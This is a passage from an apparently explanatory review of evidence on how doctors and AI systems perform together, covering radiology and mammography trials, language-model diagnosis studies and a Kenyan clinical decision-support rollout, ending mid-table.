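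Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that these averages may not apply to current AI systems, because the experiments mostly predate the leading language models and often used simple classifiers. There was some sign of improvement over time, as average synergy rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023.

### Newer studies

That improvement does not appear in a larger analysis of newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces content such as text or images and includes large language models. Augmentation was 0.53, a little lower than in 2024. Synergy was −0.35, with an interval of −0.52 to −0.18. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results brought synergy to −0.20, still clearly below zero.

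Only 171 of the effect sizes (9%) could be used to measure synergy, because the other experiments did not report how the AI performed alone. The experiments that did report it may differ from the rest. The analysis also excludes work that has not been peer reviewed, so it probably contains few results for the newest models.

AI agents did nearly all the work of this meta-analysis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the papers and extracted the numbers. The authors checked 30 papers at each stage, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 checked separate samples of 30. Claude agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data. These checks are encouraging but small, and models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

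Two findings differ from the 2024 findings. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, and dividing the work between the human and the AI was associated with more synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both as ideas to test in future experiments, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and systems that divide the work may differ in other ways.

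Meta-analyses in medicine mostly cover augmentation, and neither of the two described here tests for synergy. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025) pooled 23 studies of clinicians reading scans. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 66% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%, although the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. *Telemedicine and artificial intelligence in family medicine practice* (2026) pooled three randomized trials and found that AI roughly doubled the odds of a good result. But the trials covered skin cancer, chest pain and an irregular heartbeat, so their average is hard to interpret.

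### Is synergy a goal or a sign of reliability?

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that synergy should not be the standard for judging a human-AI team. In their view, we are justified in accepting a result if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that usually gives good results for the task. The process includes the person, the AI and the procedure they follow. They count past synergy as one piece of evidence that the process is reliable, alongside others such as validation, staff training and monitoring.

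There are good reasons not to treat synergy as essential. Nobody can improve on a perfect AI, but a person who follows it still gives reliable answers. Two poor judges can achieve synergy and still often be wrong. Measuring synergy also leaves out the time and work needed to achieve it. Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a forensic examiner who compares voices with the help of software. She and the software usually agree, and every extra check delays cases and needs an explanation that will stand up in court. Her lab may reasonably decide that a tiny gain in accuracy doesn't justify the extra checks.

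To weigh gain against cost, they define the net gain as

Δ − λc

Here Δ is the better party's error rate minus the joint error rate, c is the amount of resources used in working together, and λ is the smallest gain per unit of resources that the institution will accept. If an AI alone makes 10 errors in 100 cases and a two-minute human check of each case reduces that to 8, each avoided error takes 100 minutes of work. A hospital might spend that long to avoid a missed cancer, but a travel website probably wouldn't to catch a fake review.

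The claim that synergy is evidence of reliability is harder to defend. Suppose one team is right 65% of the time when its members score 55% and 60% alone, and another is right 94% of the time when its AI scores 95% alone. Only the first team has synergy, but a patient should prefer the second. If she already knows how often a team is right on cases like hers, learning that it beats its members tells her little more about how reliable it is.

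Synergy can still show that the two parties correct each other. If a team is right 90% of the time and each party alone 80%, some correction must be happening, which could matter if the AI gets worse after an update. If the AI alone is also right 90% of the time, the person may be approving everything. But counting the corrections is more direct and also works for teams without synergy. The knee radiologists, for example, resisted most wrong advice but were less accurate than the AI. Ferrario and colleagues also count such patterns of correction as evidence, but they give synergy a more central place.

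Synergy is more useful to whoever decides how the work should be done. A hospital that may legally use the AI alone needs to know whether adding a doctor reduces errors and by how much. Synergy is a reasonable goal for that decision, subject to its cost, and the net-gain formula includes it as one. Results vary too much between tasks and systems for the hospital to take the answer from a meta-analysis. It would need records of its own joint decisions and would have to check them again whenever the software changes.

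## Do doctors read scans better with AI?

Most AI systems that read scans are deep neural networks. The first layer typically passes small filters over the image, and each filter responds to a simple local pattern, such as an edge. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer turns them into a score for each condition. During training, an algorithm adjusts the filters until the scores fit the known answers for a large set of past scans.

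A radiologist may see the AI's score and combine it with her own judgement, or may see only a mark around a suspicious patch and look there again. A hospital can also use the score to decide how many radiologists read the scan.

### The chest X-ray experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first released in 2023, last revised in August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied what happens when radiologists see an AI's score. In the study, 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each condition, they gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad conditions, airspace opacity (a pale area where fluid, pus or blood may have filled part of the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

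The radiologists worked with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the X-ray with AI output, and all three. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that used only the image and was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. One group of 33 radiologists read every patient's X-ray with each of the four sets of information, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. Another 35 read each scan first without AI and then with it.

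Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. "Accuracy" here means agreement with those specialists, who could be wrong.

By this standard, CheXpert did better than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with a condition had an 85% chance of getting a higher score than one without it. Statistically combining the AI's output with a radiologist's judgement raised the AUC to 0.88, so the radiologists' judgement added useful information.

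When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but became no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI made radiologists more accurate when it was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the range, and these gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

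### How the radiologists weighed the AI's output

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly would have b and d equal to 1 and would count only what the AI adds to her own information. In the best-fitting version, b is 0.26, d is 0.88, and the radiologist treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own.

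Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 9. If that evidence is all new to her, she should raise her estimate to 69%. With the fitted weights, she raises it only to 34%. But if the AI's output is based on a shadow she has already considered, she should stay at 20%, so 34% is too high.

Agarwal and colleagues call underweighting AI advice "automation neglect", a form of algorithm aversion. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds that people underweight AI advice. In the model, this error alone never makes advice harmful, because adjusting too little in the right direction is still better than not adjusting at all.

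Double-counting is more dangerous because it can push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. If the radiologist already thinks the condition is likely, and the AI usually gives such patients 60%, she should lower her estimate. But if she double-counts, she may raise it because 30% is higher than 10%. By the model's estimates, double-counting reversed the direction of the AI's evidence in 22.5% of readings, and AI increased the average error on them by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25.1%, the direction was right and double-counting didn't exaggerate the evidence, and the error fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.4%, the direction was right but double-counting exaggerated the evidence, and the error rose by 3.2 points.

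Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually have either the AI or a radiologist read each scan, not both. When the AI, CheXpert, was nearly certain that a condition was absent, it helped radiologists but did better still alone. When it was unsure, radiologists did better without it. For airspace opacity, the researchers calculated the best division of work assuming that each human reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. However high that cost is, radiologists should be involved in only about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output.

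That advice depends on the radiologists' errors being hard to correct. The participants saw fifty sample outputs before they started, but they might learn more from longer use with feedback. If they combined the evidence correctly, many more scans should go to a radiologist with AI. The calculation also covers only one condition at a time. Letting the AI decide about one condition saves little work if a radiologist still has to read the same X-ray for others.

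### Which radiologists benefit?

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analyzed 140 of the same radiologists on 15 conditions. Without AI, the radiologists' errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. With AI, the change in a radiologist's average error ranged from a rise of 1.3 points to a fall of 1.4. After a correction for chance variation, error fell by an average of 0.47 points among the half who benefited more and rose by 0.36 among the other half.

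Years of experience, training in chest radiology and previous use of AI did not predict which radiologists would benefit. Neither did skill, though it can seem to if researchers use the same scans to measure both a radiologist's skill and her improvement. A radiologist who has bad luck with the scans she reads without AI will probably do better the next time, with or without AI, so AI will seem to help the weakest readers most. Yu and colleagues found this pattern, and it lost statistical significance when they used separate scans for the two measurements.

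The size of the AI's error better predicted how much radiologists benefited, with smaller gains when the AI was further from the truth. Self-knowledge may also matter, as Agarwal and colleagues cite *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) for the finding that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. These results give a hospital little reason to reserve AI for its junior staff.

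### MASAI: using AI to assign the second reader

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which used AI to choose which scans got a second reading. The program, Transpara 1.7.0, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score.

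| Risk score | Approximate share of scans | Radiologists | Marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 70% | one | no |
| 8–9 | 20% | one | yes |
| 10 | 10% | two | yes |

The radiologists saw the score from the start but read the scan once before turning on the marks, so the procedure was AI-first for the score and human-first for the marks. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They could also send difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

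Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard double reading without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval: 9% to 51%), at 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248 compared with 109,692). They recalled almost the same number of women who turned out not to have cancer (772 with AI and 765 without).

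Finding more cancers is useful only if it leads to earlier treatment of cancers that would have done harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% reduction could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Because the trial had set a limit of 20% more, the result shows that the AI procedure was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

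The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. A large drop was unlikely, because Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20–30% of interval cancers had been highly suspicious on the previous mammogram, which would be 19 to 28 of the 93. Radiologists would probably have found many of the other extra cancers at the next screening. Some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. The sensitivity figure can't show whether they are, because overdiagnosed cancers count as correct detections.

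*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* treats the extra cancers found in the AI group as a benefit rather than overdiagnosis because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, although overdiagnosed tumours may also be small and confined to the breast. It is more reassuring that the AI group had no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer (cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue), which is among the least likely to become dangerous.

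### PRAIM: when radiologists choose whether to use AI

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites from 2021 to 2023. Two radiologists still read every scan in this study, called PRAIM. The study used Vara MG, an AI that its maker updated several times during the study. The AI tagged 57% of scans as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" alert appeared only if a radiologist had already judged the scan clear. The AI showed nothing on the rest.

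The radiologists could see the "normal" tag before deciding whether to use the AI software for each scan. Some used it for scans with that tag and their old software for the others. The AI group therefore had more easy scans and fewer cancers to find, which made AI look less useful than it was. The raw cancer detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without.

Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to scans about equally likely to be in either group, given the tag and the radiologists reading them. The corrected rates were 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 18% (6% to 31%). The table compares these with the MASAI results.

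| Per 1,000 women | MASAI with AI | MASAI without AI | PRAIM with AI | PRAIM without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Invasive | 5.1 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| In situ | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Women recalled | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubled the difference, so the size of the PRAIM result depends heavily on it. The correction would fail if something other than the tag and the radiologists affected both the choice of software and the chance of cancer. Adjusting for age and breast density made no difference, and a simulated placebo showed almost no effect. These checks are encouraging, but they don't justify Eisemann and colleagues' claim that the findings are unbiased. The paper lists Vara, the company that makes the AI, among its authors' affiliations. In situ cancers make up more than half of the increase, so overdiagnosis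 is a bigger concern than in MASAI.

PRAIM is most useful for showing that the gain is probably not limited to one hospital. MASAI had 16 radiologists at one reading site and mammography machines from one manufacturer, while PRAIM had 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers.

The safety-net alert appeared on 2,233 scans. Radiologists changed their assessment on 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. That is close to the whole corrected difference of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone unnoticed, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts had correctly flagged cancer.

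### Results from other kinds of imaging

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, although doctors who use AI in colonoscopy may lose some of their own skill. But *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis on a technique that images the breast in thin slices, finds that AI assistance did not significantly improve the performance of junior or senior radiologists on any measure.

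*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an FDA-approved AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled and diagnosis did not slow down, but patient mortality did not change. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and only 12% by the second year. Agreement rates alone don't show whether radiologists had learned when the tool was right or had stopped checking it as carefully.

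### Why did screening improve?

Dropping the second reading for scans with scores of 1 to 9 explains the reduced workload in MASAI's AI group but not the extra cancers detected. Every scan in the control group had two readers, while about 90% of those in the AI group had one. If nothing else had changed, radiologists should have found slightly fewer cancers in the AI group.

Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, and studies in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a Transpara score of 10. If the cancers found by the second reader follow the same pattern, skipping the second reading for women with lower scores would miss only about 0.05 cancers per 1,000. But radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in the AI group than in the control group, so they must have made different decisions about individual scans.

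This doesn't mean that the radiologists became better at weighing evidence. Most screening mammograms are normal, and a radiologist may look harder at one with a score of 10. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged as normal, 30 for those without a tag or alert and 99 for those in the safety net, though suspicious scans would take longer anyway. The marks in MASAI may have shown radiologists something they had overlooked. The instruction to recall the top 1% may also have mattered, since it made following the AI the default for about 530 women. MASAI introduced the scores, marks and instruction together, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

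The PRAIM alerts are easier to interpret than CheXpert's probabilities. A radiologist who had already cleared a scan looked again at the place the AI marked, while the chest X-ray radiologists had to combine the AI's probability with their own when judging an ambiguous shadow. CheXpert also showed its probabilities when it was uncertain, which is when it did harm, while Vara showed nothing when it was unsure. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's output probably doesn't improve accuracy by itself, because Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of readings affected it.

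AI can also help when it reads scans separately from radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which AI read mammograms and radiologists did not see its results. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers in that study than two radiologists did (0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. This arrangement can find more cancers even if radiologists' initial readings are no more accurate.

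PRAIM also offers some support for having either the AI or radiologists read each scan, rather than both. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. That is one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every 7 in the whole group. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the AI had by itself cleared all the scans it tagged as normal, recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI, and detection still 17% higher. But the AI would have missed those 20 cancers, and the calculation can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. It also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans in the same way, although a much larger share of them would contain cancer.

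## Do doctors diagnose and treat better with a language model in tests on written cases?

Programs that read scans give a score or a mark on an image, while a language model can suggest a diagnosis in words, give reasons for it and answer questions about it. Researchers often use written cases to test whether this helps doctors. They write up the history, examination and test results from a real patient's record and ask doctors what is wrong or what to do next. Experts then score the answers without knowing who wrote them.

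A full trial compares doctors without the model, doctors with it and the model alone. Comparing the first two groups shows whether the model improves doctors' performance (augmentation). The third is needed to test whether doctors with the model do better than either alone (synergy). But the third group is only a few runs of one model, with a prompt that the researchers wrote and refined. Its score shows how well the model performs with skilled prompting, and a busy doctor may get worse results from it.

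### The diagnosis trial

Much of the later research builds on *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024). In late 2023, the researchers gave 50 American doctors, about half of them still in training, an hour to work through up to six cases. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. Half, chosen at random, could also use OpenAI's GPT-4.

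The cases came from a set of 105 that dates back to a 1994 test of four diagnostic programs. Nobody has published them, so GPT-4 can't have been trained on them. Four doctors on the research team chose cases that were neither too simple nor extremely rare. They also removed phrases that would reveal the answer. For example, "livedo reticularis", the name of a skin pattern, became "purple, red, lacy rash".

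For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. The final diagnosis earned at most two points, so the score depended mostly on how well they set out their reasoning.

The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points better than the doctors without it (2 to 30). The trial therefore found no clear augmentation and no synergy. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, however, that the first interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Doctors with GPT-4 also had 1.9 times the odds of a final diagnosis that was at least partly right (0.9 to 4.0). This difference could be due to chance, but it would matter to patients if it were real.

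### Why didn't GPT-4 help more?

The doctors may not have known how to prompt the model well. They had no training in writing prompts, and only 8 of the 50 used a language model every week. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by 5 points (−7 to 16) among doctors who used a language model more than once a month and lowered them by 0.5 points (−8 to 7) among the rest. These figures fit the explanation but are too imprecise to confirm it. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial, addressed the problem by building a version of GPT-4 designed to work with doctors.

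The doctors may also have discounted good advice, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did. All 22 whose chat logs survived had used GPT-4, but the doctors could have settled on a diagnosis early and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested neither this explanation nor the one about prompting.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Empty boxes earned no points, and a model can fill in every box within seconds, while the doctors spent about nine minutes on each case. GPT-4 scored 92%, but its advantage in finding the disease may therefore be smaller than the gap in scores.

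### The treatment trial

Decisions about treatment and further tests often have no single right answer. For example, a 2 cm nodule that a scan happens to show in the upper part of a patient's lung may well be cancer. An immediate biopsy could be best for a patient who is unlikely to come back for follow-up, while repeat scans may be enough for one who has little time left to live anyway.

The same team studied such decisions in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 doctors, 46 with GPT-4 and 46 without, worked through up to five cases each. They received the information in stages and couldn't change earlier answers. For each case, a panel of five, including two specialists, agreed on a list of answers that deserved points. In a preprint of the trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*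 (2024), the team warns that a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail, because the lists cover far more than one doctor would usually write.

This time doctors with GPT-4 did better than doctors without it, averaging 43.0% against 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors using it, although the interval for that difference runs from about 9 points in the model's favour to 7 points in the doctors' favour.

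The trial did not deduct points for wrong answers, and scores rose by about 0.3 points for every extra 100 characters. Correcting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7), though this may overcorrect, since a better answer often needs more words. The team also rated 4.2% of answers written with GPT-4 as having a high likelihood of causing harm and 8.5% as having a medium one, compared with 2.9% and 11.4% of answers written without it. There is therefore no clear sign that the higher scores came with a greater risk of harm.

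### Does AI help more with treatment than with diagnosis?

In the treatment trial, GPT-4 raised scores by 12.1 points (3.1 to 21.0) on the questions that asked for a diagnosis, compared with 6.1 points on treatment and testing decisions. The two trials seem to suggest that GPT-4 helps doctors more with treatment than with diagnosis, but this result is evidence against that.

The difference between the trials could also be due to chance. The gain was 2 points in one trial and 6.5 in the other. If we treat the trials as independent, the interval for the difference between those gains runs from roughly −3 to 12 points.

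If the difference is real, it could have several causes. GPT-4 alone outscored unaided doctors by only 8 points in the treatment trial, compared with 18 in the diagnosis trial, so doctors had a smaller gap to close. Doctors with GPT-4 in the treatment trial also spent about two minutes longer on each case than those without it, which didn't happen in the diagnosis trial. After a correction for time, there was still a gain of 5.4 points. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* also suggests the information available and the way doctors interacted with the model as possible reasons.

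How much AI helps may also depend on the kind of answer doctors have to give. A doctor can add a suggested blood test to a treatment plan without removing anything from it, but accepting a different final diagnosis means admitting that her own was wrong. If so, AI should help most when doctors are making lists, whether of treatments or of possible diagnoses.

### Newer models on the same cases

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave both sets of cases to o1-preview, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI released it in September 2024, five months after the treatment trial ended. The table shows median scores, which differ slightly from the averages above.

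| Cases | Doctors alone | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | o1-preview alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (6 cases) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Treatment (5 cases) | 34% | 41% | 42% | 89% |

On diagnosis, o1-preview had little room to improve on GPT-4, and its lead was not statistically significant. On treatment, it more than doubled GPT-4's score. The real gap may be smaller, because different doctors graded the two models' answers and the comparison doesn't correct for the length of the answers. Even so, the finding that doctors can match the model applies to GPT-4 and may not hold for its successors. No doctors used o1-preview on these cases, so nobody knows how much of its lead would have shown up in their scores.

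### The emergency department study

Brodeur and colleagues also used records from 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston emergency department. Two experienced doctors and two models, o1 and GPT-4o, read what the record contained at three points and listed possible diagnoses. Two other doctors scored the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing which doctor or model had written them. A score of 4 or 5 meant that the list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

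| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. The blinding worked, because the scorers nearly always answered "can't tell" when asked whether a list came from a person or a model. But they agreed on a score only 54% of the time, which leaves some doubt about the exact figures.

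In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), Adam Rodman, a co-author of the study, said that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department." That is an advance on tidy written cases. But in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release claiming that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The task was to write a second opinion, not to treat anyone. Brodeur and colleagues themselves say that emergency decisions are often more about urgency, where the patient should go and what to do immediately than about the exact diagnosis. They titled an earlier version of the paper *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024)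 but dropped "superhuman" from the published title.

The study compared doctors with a model but did not test them together, so it can't show augmentation or synergy. At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis of 25 patients. A doctor choosing between her own list and the model's could add only the diagnoses she got right among those 25, and the totals don't show how many there were.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

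In the emergency study, the doctors and models worked from information that other people had already gathered. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), participants had to gather information themselves. Each of the 304 difficult cases, taken from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The participant then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. One language model reveals findings only when the participant asks for them, and another judges the diagnosis.

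Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five roles. The roles are to keep a list of likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, track the cost and check for mistakes. With OpenAI's o3, the system was right in 79.9% of cases at an estimated cost of about $2,400 each, or 85.5% at about $7,200. On its own, o3 was right in 78.6% at $7,850, so the five roles mostly saved money.

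The 21 doctors in the study, all generalists, were right in 19.9% of cases at an average cost of $2,963. They worked on only the 56 newest cases, but those were no harder for the AI systems than the rest. The doctors could not use any online source, mainly because the answers are online. They probably had little chance of doing well, because a journal chose the cases for being hard and instructive, and a family doctor would normally send such patients to a specialist.

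In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reported on a peer-reviewed study in which MAI-DxO again beat generalists and chose cheaper tests, this time on two sets of cases, still with simulated patients. The figures above come from the 2025 preprint, which did not test doctors working with the system.

### RareLens: doctors and a newer system together

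Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested doctors and AI together in *RareLens*. RareLens queries several language models about the same patient and uses another program, trained on past cases, to weigh their answers. In their tests, it was more accurate than any single model they tried, including OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5.

In the part of the study with doctors, 23 physicians from ten hospitals worked on 1,287 past cases, of which 371 involved a rare disease. The procedure was human-first, meaning they committed to an answer before they saw the system's output. A rare case counted as a full success only if every stage was right: noticing that the disease might be rare, diagnosing it, choosing a treatment and predicting the outcome. Doctors achieved this in 0.8% of rare cases without RareLens and 10.0% with it, which is a large augmentation, but there was no synergy because RareLens alone achieved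 it in 21.3%.

The final gap between RareLens and the doctors who used it is wider than the gap at any one stage because errors accumulate. At the first stage, RareLens caught 78.4% of rare cases and the assisted doctors caught 56.9%, a ratio of 1.4. The ratio rose to 1.6 after the first diagnosis and 2.1 by the end.

At the first stage, seeing the output led doctors to correct 49.8% of their wrong answers and abandon 7.3% of their right ones, so they were fairly good at telling right advice from wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors kept the other half of their wrong answers because they distrusted the system or stuck with their first idea, but the researchers did not measure either. They also suspect that the advice came too late to shape the doctors' thinking, which only a trial that varies when doctors see the advice can test.

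### How far can we trust written cases?

Having seen the cases in training, a common worry, probably doesn't explain the models' results. Both GPT-4 trials used cases that the model could not have seen. o1-preview included the right diagnosis for 79.8% of the journal cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published later. That drop could be chance, but judging by the percentages, there were only about 34 later cases, too few to rule out a moderate effect. MAI-DxO did about as well on the newest cases as on older ones.

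The choice of cases is a bigger problem. None of the patients in Microsoft's test was healthy, so it could not measure false alarms. RareLens shows how much the mix of patients can matter. In its main screening test, about 27% of patients had a rare disease, and 82% of its alerts were correct. If only 5% had one, about 39% of alerts would be correct at the same sensitivity (77.8%) and specificity (93.5%). The emergency study is stronger here because it selected its patients at random.

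The ban on outside resources affects Microsoft's comparison but not the two GPT-4 trials, in which every doctor could use the usual references. In general, unfair conditions distort a comparison between doctors and a model more than one between doctors who have a model and doctors who don't, because both groups of doctors face the same conditions.

Text-only cases may also hide what doctors can contribute. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is struggling to breathe or hear that he is confused, but in these tests she reads the same words as the model. That removes most of the broken-leg cases, in which the doctor has information that the model lacks, and so makes synergy harder to achieve than it might be in a clinic. Only studies of real care can show whether doctors would use that extra information well, since the clinicians in Meehl's comparisons often had more information than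 the formula and still did no better.

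## What happens when AI checks clinicians in real clinics?

Some of the best evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, that handles more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training plus an internship. Penda built AI Consult, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinical officers' notes while they work.

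WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit in which the tool helped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box on her screen showed a prompt to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The alert was useful because it led her to collect new evidence, which GPT-4o could not have done with only her notes.

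### How AI Consult works

In the first version of the tool, released in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button and choose which part of the visit they wanted feedback on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Asking for feedback interrupted the visit. A button also does little to catch errors that clinicians don't suspect, since a clinician who is sure that a child has a cold has no reason to press it.

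The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever a clinician fills in a field, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, and moves on to the next, the software sends GPT-4o the notes so far, along with a summary of local guidelines and examples of good and bad entries. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician can ignore, and red as a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing. She can then change her entry, which triggers a new check, or keep it.

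Penda first tried running the check only when the patient was leaving for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models that might have given better advice, because speed mattered so much.

The procedure is mostly human-first, because the clinician enters each decision before the program comments on it. But the program can comment on her notes before she has settled on a diagnosis, so her first diagnosis isn't always independent of the AI.

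### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. In the end, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. The program also checked the second group's notes but hid the results from them, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

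A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits on a scale of 1 to 5 without knowing which group each came from. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows the results from March onwards, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool.

| Part of the visit | Fall in errors with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
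| Patient's history and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
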